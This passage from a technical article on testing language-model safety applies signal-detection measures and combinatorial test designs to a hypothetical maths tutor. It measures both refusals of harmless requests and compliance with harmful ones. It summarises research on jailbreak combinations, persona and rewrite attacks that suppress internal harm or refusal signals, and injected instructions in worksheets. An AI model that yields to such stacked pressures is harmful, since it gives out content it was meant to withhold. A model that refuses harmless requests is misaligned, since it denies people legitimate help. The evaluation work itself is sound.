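where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher criterion means fewer refusals of both kinds.

In the invented example below, pressure A makes a model less prone to refuse, pressure B makes it worse at discriminating, and pressure C has the same effect as A.

| Pressure | d′ | c | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
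|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| A | 2.56 | 0.5 | 21.7% | 3.7% |
| B | 1.56 | 0 | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| A and B | 1.56 | 0.5 | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| A and C | 2.56 | 1.0 | 38.9% | 1.1% |

A test with only harmful requests cannot distinguish A from B, or the combination of A and B from that of A and C. Using only harmless requests would miss the combined effect of A and B, because the refusal rate on those requests returns to 10% while compliance with harmful requests almost quadruples. In both combinations the shifts in d′ add up, as do the shifts in c, but compliance with harmful requests exceeds the 33.4% predicted by adding the percentage-point changes.

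Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured the criterion and discriminability in 13 models. They used eight types of system prompt, including ones that prioritise answering, refusing or asking for clarification, and wrote each type at three levels of clarity. Prompt type accounted for 28.6% of the variation in the criterion and 8.0% in discriminability, after excluding the variation that the other factors explained.

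Switching from prompts that favour answering to prompts that favour refusal lowered the average criterion from 0.553 to 0.302, and it fell in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ (the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones) of 2.4, close to the average, that shift would cut harmful compliance from about 26% to 18% and raise refusals of harmless requests from about 4% to 7%. Clearer instructions also made models more willing to refuse, but did not reliably improve d′.

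Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment crosses prompt type with clarity, but the published tests on d′ and c include only main effects, so any interaction between the two is counted as noise. They also varied only the system prompt, and say it is an open question whether their findings hold once conversation history and retrieved text are added. They tested the three commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests, too few to estimate precisely how well any one of them discriminates.

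Even a blank image can shift a model's criterion for refusing requests. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to text requests in 22 model settings. The criterion clearly shifted in 17 settings, becoming stricter in ten and looser in seven. Refusals of both harmful and harmless requests clearly changed in 14 settings, always in the same direction. In half of the settings, the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones also changed, usually for the worse, so the effect was not purely a shift in the criterion.

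In most settings the image came after the request. These models process text from left to right, so the image couldn't alter how they had processed the request, but refusals changed anyway. The image must therefore have affected a later step, closer to the decision to refuse. If several pressures act at that step, their effects on the criterion could add up even if the pressures have nothing else in common.

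Other pressures weaken the model's recognition of harm. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found separate internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, which are nearly independent in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Successful persona attacks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active. Successful rewrites of the request suppressed the harmfulness signal, and requests disguised as code suppressed both.

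A persona and a rewrite could therefore act on different signals inside the model. Since single attacks succeeded by suppressing only one signal, adding the second technique might help only on requests where the first fails. This is a prediction, because Chua and colleagues examined each attack separately. The two signals also correspond only loosely to d′ and c, which are calculated from replies. A model that internally represents requests as harmful but answers them anyway has a low d′.

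### Why a combination can do worse than its parts

Some combinations of pressures cause fewer failures than we would expect from their separate effects, for at least three possible reasons. The simplest is that one transformation erases another before the prompt reaches the model, which is why Bugnot and colleagues checked that both were still present.

Adding layers to a jailbreak could reduce harmful output without making the model more cautious, because the model may no longer understand the request. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* compared scores on biology and science questions with and without jailbreaks. With jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Jailbreaks that added more text generally lowered scores more (a rank correlation of 0.69), and weaker models often failed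 to decode disguised questions. However, one complex automated attack lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%, so complexity doesn't always greatly reduce performance.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that attacks with similar success rates differ widely in how much they degrade the answers. It also reported that more capable models fare no better, but the newer results for Claude contradict this. Whether lost understanding appears as interference depends on whether the judge counts any compliance as a success or only useful help.

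Finally, adding a second technique may make a prompt look more suspicious, even if the first disguised it well. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) found that requests with obvious attack patterns, such as orders to override earlier guidance, generally passed a safety filter less often than requests that resembled ordinary questions. This evidence is indirect because it compares whole attack methods instead of adding a technique to a fixed prompt.

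Each explanation predicts a different result when an evaluator changes one part of the test.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| One technique erases the other | Insert both into the prompt unchanged, using a script | The interference disappears |
| The model no longer understands | Put harmless questions with known answers in the same wrapping | Accuracy is lower with both techniques than with either alone |
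| The combination looks suspicious | Put harmless requests in the same wrapping and count refusals | Refusals are more common with both techniques than with either alone |

The replies to harmful requests can also help show whether a combination works less well because the model becomes suspicious or because it misunderstands. Suppose a story alone gets harmful answers to 60 of 100 requests, and adding a second technique reduces this to 40. Suspicion is a plausible cause if the 20 lost successes became refusals, while misunderstanding is more likely if they became muddled or irrelevant answers. The accuracy test is still necessary because a model may also refuse text it can't read. In an open model, the evaluator could measure the harmfulness and refusal signals. Suspicion should make at least one of them stronger under the combination than under the story alone.

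Suspicion best explains the audit experiment, in which a career inducement made models less likely to change an estimate. The inducement was a fixed sentence, so nothing erased it, and many models referred the matter to someone more senior, which suggests that they understood it. When gaslighting is combined with fictional framing, misunderstanding is unlikely because neither technique encodes the request, but either a weakened story or suspicion could explain the result.

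## Test suites that cover every small combination

An evaluator can test explanations for interference only after finding a combination of pressures with odd effects, and eight on/off pressures can be combined in 256 ways. Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models, with programs that had too many settings to test every combination. They settled on testing every small combination of settings, with each test covering many of them at once.

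### Six tests for every pair

In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) write a covering array as CA_λ(N; t, k, v). It is a table with N rows and k columns, where each row is a test and each column is a factor with v levels. In any t columns, every combination of their levels appears in at least λ rows. The array's strength is t, and its index is λ. Software testers normally use an index of 1, so an array of strength 2 contains every pair of levels from different factors at least once.

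The eight pressures on the maths tutor form 28 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of levels (both absent, both present, or either one present alone), which makes 112 combinations. The following six tests contain all of them, with 1 for present and 0 for absent.

| Test | Hostile tone | Urgency | Expert role | Fictional frame | Claimed authority | Injected instruction | Escalation | Long prior context |
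|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Test 1 has neither a hostile tone nor an injected instruction, tests 2 and 5 have only the hostile tone, tests 4 and 6 have only the injected instruction, and test 3 has both.

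Six tests can cover every combination of present and absent for all 28 pairs of eight pressures. Test 1 leaves out every pressure, which covers "both absent" for every pair. Each pressure then appears in exactly three of the other five tests, and no two pressures appear in the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five must overlap, so at least one test contains both pressures. Because the groups differ, each pressure also appears in at least one test without the other. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests are enough for up to ten pressures.

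The nine cells of one-at-a-time testing contain 84 of the 112 combinations, or 75%. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, call this share "value combination coverage". Across 295,624 test suites for open-source programs, they found it to be a valid predictor of how many faults a suite detects. For pressures, though, 75% would be misleading, because the 28 missing combinations are exactly those in which two pressures occur together.

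The six tests include only 40 of the 56 possible trios of pressures, and none combines a hostile tone, an expert role and an injected instruction. Covering all trios takes an array of strength 3. Kuhn and colleagues print one with 13 tests for ten on/off factors, which have 1,024 possible combinations, and deleting any two of its columns leaves an array for eight factors. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log k, where v is the number of levels per factor, t is the strength and k is the number of factors. Adding pressures therefore adds few tests, while adding levels or raising the strength adds many.

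A test suite is harder to build when some combinations are impossible. If "long prior context absent" meant an empty history instead of a short one, escalation could not occur without a long context. Only test 3 has that combination, so the evaluator would have to change it and fit the other combinations that only test 3 covers into other tests.

### Why small combinations were enough for software

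*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven whose control program fails whenever the power is high and the timer is at 20 minutes. The failure depends on only two parameters, so any test with those two values will reveal it. If every failure in a program depended on at most t parameters, an array of strength t would reveal them all, just as testing every combination would.

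In 1999, NIST researchers began investigating whether that condition holds. They read reports of real failures and counted how many parameters had to take particular values to trigger each one. The table gives cumulative shares from the 2010 guide. The first four rows come from studies published between 2001 and 2004, and the last two from 2006.

| System | One parameter | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four |
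|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| NASA science database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% |
| Network security software | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance module | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% |

No failure in these data required more than six parameters. Depending on the system, tests of all pairs would have found 53% to 97% of the failures, and tests of all trios 74% to 99%. NIST therefore regards pairs as too weak for critical software and recommends covering combinations of four to six parameters, which it calls "effectively exhaustive". NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that even this coverage does not guarantee finding every defect.

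NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* describes its whole collection of data as "certainly not conclusive". Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance module. Failure reports also cover only failures that somebody noticed, so a fault that needs seven unusual settings at once could remain in a program for years without entering the data. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also point out that some browser and server reports were ambiguous, and that cautious readings may have overstated the number of conditions.

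The structure of programs may explain the pattern. A program chooses what to do next by checking conditions, and most checks involve few variables. Among 7,685 such checks in aircraft software, 74.1% involved one variable and 98.2% involved at most three. A fault behind such a check needs only a few settings to trigger it. In most of the failure data, failures tend to involve somewhat more variables than single checks do, perhaps because one check can sit inside another.

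Security researchers adopted the method too. In *Combinatorial Security Testing*, Simos, Leithner and colleagues (2026) discuss advances in the ten years since they began using high-strength arrays to find vulnerabilities, and current security problems the methods may help with. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods in Cybersecurity Testing* describes a test set for cryptographic software that was 700 times smaller than the exhaustive set and detected the same faults. Another project found dozens of vulnerabilities in an industrial web application. In an earlier NIST analysis of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, one parameter was enough to trigger 93%, and none needed more than three. All of this work concerns conventional software, where a tester can usually expect the same input to produce the same result.

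### Where the argument weakens for language models

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo say their argument holds only if each variable has a small set of discrete values and the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. A hostile tone has no fixed set of values, so an evaluator has to let one or two sentences represent all hostile phrasing. Panda and Rai's results show how risky that is, since freely written versions of a style worked far more often than fixed templates. The second condition is a problem for escalation, which is by definition a sequence of events.

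The explanation based on short checks doesn't apply to language models either. A model adds up many small contributions at every layer, so nothing in its structure limits a failure to two or three pressures. Suppose each of the eight pressures adds 2 to an internal score and the model complies once the score reaches 12. Failure then takes at least six pressures, which happens in 37 of the 256 combinations, but all six tests in the array pass because none contains more than five. An array of strength 6 would catch this failure but needs at least 2⁶ = 64 tests. Adding one test with all eight pressures would also catch it, though that test would miss any failure that one of the pressures suppresses.

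Evaluators therefore can't use NIST's figures to determine what share of a model's failures needs one pressure, two or five. The closest evidence so far comes from Ma and colleagues' steering experiment, in which pairwise interactions still left much of the variation unexplained, partly because of fitting error. The experiment didn't test refusal, but it gives no reason to assume that testing pairs of pressures is enough.

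### Failures that happen only some of the time

A covering array with an index of 1 assumes that a test containing the faulty combination will fail. A language model may fail on only some runs of the same test. As with repeated attacks, the chance of at least one failure in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the cell's failure rate. For p = 5%, a single run misses the failure 95% of the time. Reaching a 95% chance of seeing it takes

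n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

or 59 runs. A failure rate of 1% takes 299 runs, while a rate of 50% takes only five.

Running each of the six tests 59 times takes 354 runs, more than the 256 needed to run every cell of the full factorial once. The full factorial would also be slightly more likely to find a failure. Suppose a hostile tone and an injected instruction together cause failures 5% of the time, whatever the other pressures are. Both are present in 64 of the 256 cells, so one run of each cell has a 96% chance of showing at least one failure. In the array they occur together only in test 3, so the 295 runs of the other five tests cannot reveal this failure.

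No other covering array could reduce the number of tests much here, because including each combination of two on/off levels 59 times takes at least 4 × 59 = 236 tests. With three levels per pressure, the minimum is 9 × 59 = 531 tests, compared with 6,561 cells. With 20 on/off pressures, the minimum is still 236, compared with about a million cells. Covering arrays are therefore most useful when testing every cell even once would take too many tests, or when the failures of interest are frequent.

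Evaluators usually run each test on many requests. If the 5% failure rate is an average over requests, 59 different requests can replace 59 repetitions. That would show whether a combination causes failures in general, but it would reveal little about any particular request, because each is tried only once.

### Masked pairs and unexplained failures

A test can include a pair of pressures without giving that pair a chance to cause a failure. In the array, the hostile tone and the injected instruction appear together only in test 3, along with urgency, claimed authority and escalation. If the urgency makes the tutor answer at once, the tutor may never open the worksheet that contains the injection. The urgency then masks the pair, and test 3 passes even though a hostile pupil without a deadline would have triggered the failure.

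Strictly, this failure depends on three levels: hostile tone present, injection present and urgency absent. An array of strength 3 must include that combination, so at least one test would include both the hostile tone and the injection, without urgency to mask the failure. If claimed authority could also mask it, the evaluator would need an array of strength 4. Recording whether the model read the worksheet is an easier safeguard in this case, because it shows that test 3 never tested the injection.

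A failing test may not show which combination caused the failure. Suppose test 3 fails, the other five pass, and the model behaves the same way on every run. Test 3 contains 28 pairs of levels, and 19 of them also appear in tests that passed, so none of those 19 is sufficient to cause the failure. Of the remaining nine, two are pairs of pressures that are both present (hostile tone with injected instruction, and urgency with claimed authority). The other seven include an absent pressure, such as an injected instruction without a long prior context. The cause could also be a combination of three or more levels.

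NIST's *Our Research Program* lists fault localisation, the search for the combination behind a failure, as a separate line of research. The evaluator could remove the five pressures in test 3 one at a time and see which removals stop the failure. If failures occur on only some runs, the evaluator must also repeat each of those five follow-up tests, and can no longer rule out a pair after a single pass in the original tests.

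### Six orders out of 24

Some arrays cover the order of events. In a sequence covering array of strength t, any t events occur in every possible order in at least one test, though other events may come between them. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, used one to test whether GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options moved. Four options have 24 orders, and the researchers tested these six:

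ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

With D removed, the six sequences are ABC, BAC, BCA, CAB, CBA and ACB, which are all the possible orders of A, B and C. The same is true for any other three options. Six tests are the minimum, because three options have six orders and each test can contain only one of them.

For each question, the researchers compared the model's answer in the original order with its answers in the six new ones, and counted the question as inconsistent if any of the six differed. The share of inconsistent questions ranged from 21% in marketing to 98% in algebra. In four subjects they also ran all 23 alternative orders. The last column below shows the number of inconsistent questions found with six orders divided by the number found with all 23.

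| Subject | Inconsistent in six orders | Correct in original order | Share of the full set's detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 29% | 86 of 100 | 78% |
| College computer science | 79% | 53 of 98 | 88% |
| Business ethics | 63% | 63 of 100 | 90% |
| Algebra | 98% | 21 of 100 | 100% |

Running about a quarter of the tests revealed most of the inconsistent questions. But the experiment didn't compare the carefully chosen orders with six random ones, so it doesn't show that the choice was responsible. If a question's answer changed in a third of all orders, six random orders would reveal the inconsistency about 91% of the time. The detection rate was lowest in foreign policy, where the model answered most questions correctly and probably changed its answers in fewer orders.

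The model answered 21% of algebra questions correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that guesses will give inconsistent answers whether or not the options are reordered. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes answered differently when they repeated the same order, and they conclude that arrays for language models may need an index above 1. Asking each question six more times in its original order would have shown how much of the inconsistency came from randomness.

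The same six orders could schedule four pressures in a conversation, for example a hostile remark, a claim of authority, a deadline and a web page with an injected instruction. Islam and colleagues found that order can matter when they swapped the authority and consensus pressures that followed the model's first answer. The array would not help with testing escalation, because the steps of an escalation have a fixed order.

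### Distorted images with distorted questions

The best way to measure what a reduced suite misses is to run every combination and then check which failures the smaller suite would have found. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for four open models that answer questions about images. They used five kinds of image distortion, such as blur and compression, and five kinds of text distortion, such as typing errors and misread characters, each at four strengths. Each of the 1,500 questions therefore had 20 distorted images, 20 distorted texts, and 400 combinations of the two. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question contained misread characters, but answered "Brown" when both distortions were present.

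The main results concern questions that a model answered correctly without distortion and under all 40 single distortions.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed all single tests | 540 | 658 |
| Failure rate across all joint tests | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Questions that failed at least one joint test | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| Questions that still failed somewhere after passing the 25 strongest joint tests | 14.1% | 11.4% |

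The two failure figures differ so much because each question had 400 chances to fail. The average failure rate was 0.5%, but more than a quarter of the questions that had passed every test of a single pressure failed under at least one combination. The failures were concentrated in a minority of questions, since a 0.5% rate spread evenly and independently would have affected about 87% of all questions.

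Chance explains few of these failures. The models always picked the most likely next word, and when Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% recurred. Grading errors matter somewhat more, since a manual review fully supported 57 of 71 failures. In every failure analyzed, the model had answered correctly when only the image was distorted and when only the text was, so most of them are real joint failures.

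Wan and Wang then compared methods for choosing 25 joint tests per question. The figures are the share of vulnerable questions each method found.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array of strength 2 | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random choice but did worse than starting with the strongest distortions. Wan and Wang tried 64 arrays, and even the best one found fewer vulnerable questions than the strongest-first order did.

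What the arrays miss depends partly on what the tester counts as a factor. Wan and Wang used four factors: the kind of image distortion, its strength, the kind of text distortion and its strength. Twenty-five tests then cover every pair of levels, but they test each kind of image distortion with each kind of text distortion only once, at one of 16 combinations of strength. The wrong answer "Brown" required a particular kind and strength of both distortions, so it was a four-factor failure. If Wan and Wang had instead treated the 20 images and 20 texts as the levels of two factors, covering every pair would have taken all 400 tests. Someone evaluating pressures on a language model makes the same choice when deciding whether "hostile tone" and "strength of hostility" are one factor or two.

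Testing only the strongest levels misses some failures. Qwen2.5-VL answered 448 questions correctly in all 25 of the strongest tests, but got 63 of them wrong at some weaker setting. A stronger text distortion in this study doesn't contain the weaker one, so it may alter different words, just as a more hostile message may contain different insults.

The learned order ranks combinations by how often they broke the other three models on a separate set of images. It worked best because the models tended to fail under similar combinations. Collecting these results from scratch would take more than 300,000 calls, so the method mainly suits teams that already have complete results for earlier models. The study also used ordinary distortions and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Jailbreak techniques might transfer less well between models, since no pair of techniques in Bugnot and colleagues'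 study worked better than its individual techniques on all three models they tested.

### Predicting the combinations that nobody ran

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses small combinations to estimate the results of larger ones. Three distortions at six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations. One has no distortion, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. The system runs the 91 combinations with at most two distortions and trains a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the other 125.

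The researchers tested this on four image tasks and one language task, for which they also ran every cell. The average error over groups of cells was generally below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer calls to the model under test. The error reached 10.9 points for the group with the most severe three-way combinations, none of which were in the random forest's training data. With the same number of tests, training on the smallest combinations gave better predictions than training on a random selection.

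For eight on/off pressures, the equivalent suite has 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 tests, covering no pressure, each single pressure and each pair. These tests also form a covering array of strength 2. The suite has about six times as many tests as the smallest such array, but it tests each pair with no other pressure present to mask its effect, and at most two pressures could have caused any failure. Results for the other 219 combinations would have to be predicted.

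Those predictions are weakest where a safety evaluator most needs them, because a random forest averages results from its training data and can't predict a failure rate higher than the highest it has seen. If a model fails at most 10% of the time under any pair of pressures but 60% of the time under some trio, the forest will predict at most 10% for that trio. Distortions that gradually reduce accuracy rarely cause such jumps, but refusals might fail this way if a model has backup features that take over until enough pressures have suppressed them all. The results provide little evidence about whether refusals do, since the only language task used RoBERTa, a small classifier, to judge whether two questions had the same meaning after changes such as typing errors and synonyms.

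Arif and colleagues also describe a shortcut for distortions that act independently, which is to multiply the model's success rates under each one. If the model is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate distortions, it should be right 50.4% of the time under all three. This is independent action without the correction for errors the model makes even on undistorted text. RoBERTa was right 91.2% of the time on undistorted text. Two distortions with no effect would leave its accuracy there, but the shortcut would predict 83.2%, so a test based on it could lead to a false finding of interaction.

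### Coverage is not a failure rate

An array of strength 2 includes every pair of levels in at least one test. If a pair always causes a failure, whatever else is present, at least one test will fail. The array guarantees only that these input pairs are tested, so a suite can achieve full coverage without finding any failures.

Researchers have also tried to measure coverage inside the model. *RACC* (2026) scores a test suite by the combinations of internal concepts it activates. On one benchmark, adding jailbreaks raised one such score by 26.8% on average, about twice the increase from the comparison suite. The score evidently responds to inputs that safety tests should include. It is less certain that a suite with a higher score finds more failures. Wan and Wang cite earlier work in which increasing neuron coverage did not reliably improve defect detection.

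An evaluator also cannot determine the effects of pressures from a covering array's results. Describing eight pressures takes 37 numbers (one overall average, eight main effects and 28 pairwise interactions), but the array supplies only six failure rates. Even the estimate of a main effect can be wrong. Suppose only the expert role matters, and the tutor fails 60% of the time when it is present and never when it is absent. The role is present in tests 2, 4 and 5. The three tests with a hostile tone (2, 3 and 5) then have an average failure rate of 40%, and the other three average 20%. Hostile tone appears to add 20 percentage points, although it has no effect, because the expert role is present in two of the three hostile tests and only one of the others.

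The 30% average over the six tests doesn't estimate the failure rate in real use either, because five of the tests combine four or five pressures, and few pupils are hostile, hurried, escalating and falsely claiming to be the teacher in the same conversation. To estimate the pressures' effects, an evaluator needs a design that balances each pressure against the others, such as a fractional factorial.

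## Choosing which combinations to test

The maths tutor's developer could test combinations of pressures to estimate how often the tutor gives away answers in ordinary use, to find the combination that most often makes it do so, or to learn which pressures change one another's effects. Each aim requires a different sample of combinations.

Suppose one pupil in 20 is hostile and, independently, one in 100 pastes in a worksheet containing an injected instruction. A random sample of 10,000 real conversations would estimate the everyday failure rate well, but only about five of them would contain both pressures, too few to measure an interaction. A full factorial design with 10,000 runs would include both pressures in about 2,500 of them, but its average failure rate would not predict the everyday rate. A search for the worst combination would use most of its runs on a few promising combinations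 and reveal little about the others.

### Running a fraction of the cells

To map the effects of combined pressures with fewer runs, an evaluator can use a fractional factorial design, which tests only some of the combinations, chosen so that each pressure is present in half of those tested. The drawback is aliasing, which means the evaluator can't tell some effects apart.

Hostile tone, urgency and an expert role, each present or absent, make eight combinations. The invented results below cover four of them, with +1 for present and −1 for absent. The fourth column is the product of the urgency and role columns.

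| Cell | Tone | Urgency | Role | Urgency × role | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone only | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0% |
| Urgency only | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Role only | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0% |
| All three | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 40% |

Suppose the tutor fails 40% of the time when urgency and role occur together and never otherwise, so tone has no effect. The two cells with tone have an average failure rate of 20% and the two without it average 0%, so tone appears to add 20 points. Because the tone column is identical to the urgency × role column, no analysis of these four cells can separate the two effects, however many times the evaluator runs them.

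A design's resolution, written in Roman numerals, shows how bad the aliasing is. The example has resolution III, in which main effects are mixed with pairwise interactions. At resolution IV, main effects are free of pairwise interactions, but some of those interactions are mixed with one another. At resolution V, they are mixed only with interactions among three or more factors. These are the options that NIST lists for eight on/off factors:

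| Cells | Resolution | What happens to the 28 pairwise interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | IV | All are mixed with other pairs |
| 32 | IV | 13 are separate and 15 are mixed with other pairs |
| 64 | V | All are separate from one another |
| 128 | VIII | All are mixed only with interactions of six or more factors |

In the 32-cell design, the 13 pairs whose interactions can be estimated separately are those that include either of two particular factors. An evaluator who mainly suspects hostile tone and injected instructions could assign them to those two positions and halve the number of cells. NIST also mentions a 48-cell design for estimating every main effect and pairwise interaction.

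To build a 64-cell design for the tutor, the evaluator runs every combination of the first six pressures, from hostile tone to injected instruction. The evaluator adds escalation only to cells that contain exactly one or three of hostile tone, urgency, expert role and fictional frame. Long prior context is added by the same rule, using hostile tone, urgency, claimed authority and injected instruction. This version includes the cell with no pressures, which is needed for many comparisons.

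The design can estimate all 8 main effects and 28 pairwise interactions if the higher-order effects are small. If they aren't, the estimate for hostile tone with urgency, for example, also includes the three-way interaction of role, fictional frame and escalation. The design has 64 cells and 37 coefficients, including the intercept, which leaves 27 comparisons for checking whether the higher-order effects are small. If many of these comparisons are larger than the noise, the pairwise estimates aren't reliable.

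The 64 cells are also a covering array of strength 4, because every combination of levels of any four pressures occurs in exactly four of them. Eleven of the cells contain six or more pressures, so testing them would also reveal the failure that needs at least six of the eight, which the six-test array missed. The fitted map would wrongly represent that failure as main effects and pairwise interactions, but the evaluator would still know that it exists.

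Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution V design to test five changes to a small language model's architecture and training. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each, and the estimates of pairwise interactions from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.94. But each pairwise interaction was aliased with the interaction of the other three changes, and a real three-way effect would have recurred just as reliably. Separating the two effects would require training combinations outside those 16.

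According to *Creating clear designs*, a resolution V design needs 128 cells for 9 to 11 on/off factors, 256 for 12 to 17, and 512 for 18 to 23. For 20 pressures, 512 cells is still a tiny share of the million or so possible.

### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

Fractional designs rely on three regularities. Sparsity means only a few effects matter. Hierarchy means main effects tend to be larger than pairwise interactions, which tend to be larger than three-way ones. Heredity means two factors are more likely to interact if at least one has a sizeable main effect.

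Li's 2006 thesis, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, examined these regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. It also found that most of the active pairwise interactions were synergistic, meaning that when the main effects raise the outcome, the interactions raise it further. The data predate language models, so they justify trying a fractional design first but not trusting its assumptions.

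After the first round of runs, Sengupta assumed sparsity, meaning that most of the 15 effects were really zero, and estimated the noise from their spread. The repeated runs showed that the noise was only about a sixth of that estimate. Many of the effects were real, and the first analysis had mistaken some of them for noise.

Crossovers are a bigger problem because they violate hierarchy and can violate heredity. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) gives a harmless example, where the outcome is the average number of words in a reply.

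| | English reply | Norwegian reply |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 | 344.6 |

Switching to a Norwegian prompt shortens English replies by 159.6 words and lengthens Norwegian ones by 140.8. These effects average to a reduction of 9.4 words, so a screening test that kept only factors with large main effects would discard the prompt's language. The "main effect" of −159.7 words reported in the paper is the effect when the reply is in English. Regression software that codes levels as 0 and 1 reports each factor's effect with the other factor at 0, which many readers mistake for an average.

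Hierarchy can also depend on the scale. In the well-defended model described earlier, two pressures each added 3 to the log-odds of failure and did not interact on that scale. In percentage points, their interaction was 23.4, larger than either main effect (13.4 each). An evaluator who expects very low failure rates without pressure should therefore fit the map in log-odds, then convert the fitted values to percentages to see how much each combination raises the failure rate.

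### Impossible and crowded combinations

Standard fractional factorial designs assume that every combination can be tested. When some combinations are impossible, the evaluator can list the possible ones and use an algorithm to choose a D-optimal design, the subset that makes the estimates jointly most precise.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used one to study systems that look up documents before answering. Their eight factors had two to five levels each, which gives 30,720 possible configurations. They planned 242 runs, enough in principle to estimate every main effect and pairwise interaction, but completed only 167. They dropped 63 after a separate test showed no benefit from one component, and 12 timed out. Estimating all the pairwise interactions takes 232 coefficients, too many to estimate from 167 configurations.

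Levy and colleagues instead compared some complete systems with the sum of separately measured gains. The separate gains from three techniques for document retrieval added up to 46.6%, but the techniques together improved it by 17.2%. As in Jadhav and colleagues' coding study, the shortfall doesn't identify the pairs responsible. Testing more levels of each pressure greatly increases the number of coefficients. Eight pressures with three levels each would need 129 coefficients, compared with 37 for on/off pressures.

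Other combinations are possible but put too many pressures in one prompt. A prompt containing all eight would be long and odd, and a model might fail on it for those reasons alone. *TCARD* (Xie, Lekivetz and Deng, 2026) develops designs in which every run switches on exactly k of p factors. One application is choosing components for a prompt, since long prompts can weaken a model's reasoning well before they fill its context window.

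In the ideal design of this kind, each factor appears in the same number of runs, and so does each pair. With n runs, the targets are

runs per factor = nk / p

runs per pair = nk(k − 1) / (p(p − 1))

For eight pressures taken four at a time, 14 runs can meet both targets exactly, with each pressure in seven runs and each pair in three. The runs can also be chosen so that every trio appears exactly once. For many other numbers of runs, the targets aren't whole numbers, so Xie and colleagues provide an algorithm that swaps factors within runs to get as close to the targets as it can.

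Keeping the number of pressures constant also keeps prompt length roughly constant, which removes a confounder. But it hides any effect that the pressures share. If each of the eight added 5 percentage points to the failure rate, all 14 runs would have the same rate, and no pressure would seem to matter. To measure a pressure's own effect, and not just its effect relative to the others, an evaluator has to add runs with fewer pressures or none.

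### Choosing cells at random

Evaluators can also switch each pressure on or off at random in every run. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, proved that switching each factor on with probability one half is close to optimal for estimating interactions up to any chosen order. Evaluators can therefore start collecting data before deciding whether to estimate interactions among pairs or trios, although trios will need far more data.

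Random selection suits language models because a script can assemble a different combination for every request without extra work. With thousands of runs on eight pressures, all 256 combinations appear, and no two effects are permanently aliased. With only 64 runs, a planned fraction is better, because the columns of a random design will correlate by chance. The proof assumes the same amount of noise in every combination, but the noise in a pass/fail outcome depends on the failure rate. Shyamal and colleagues extend the method to several rounds, using the results so far to set the next round's probabilities.

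### How many runs an interaction needs

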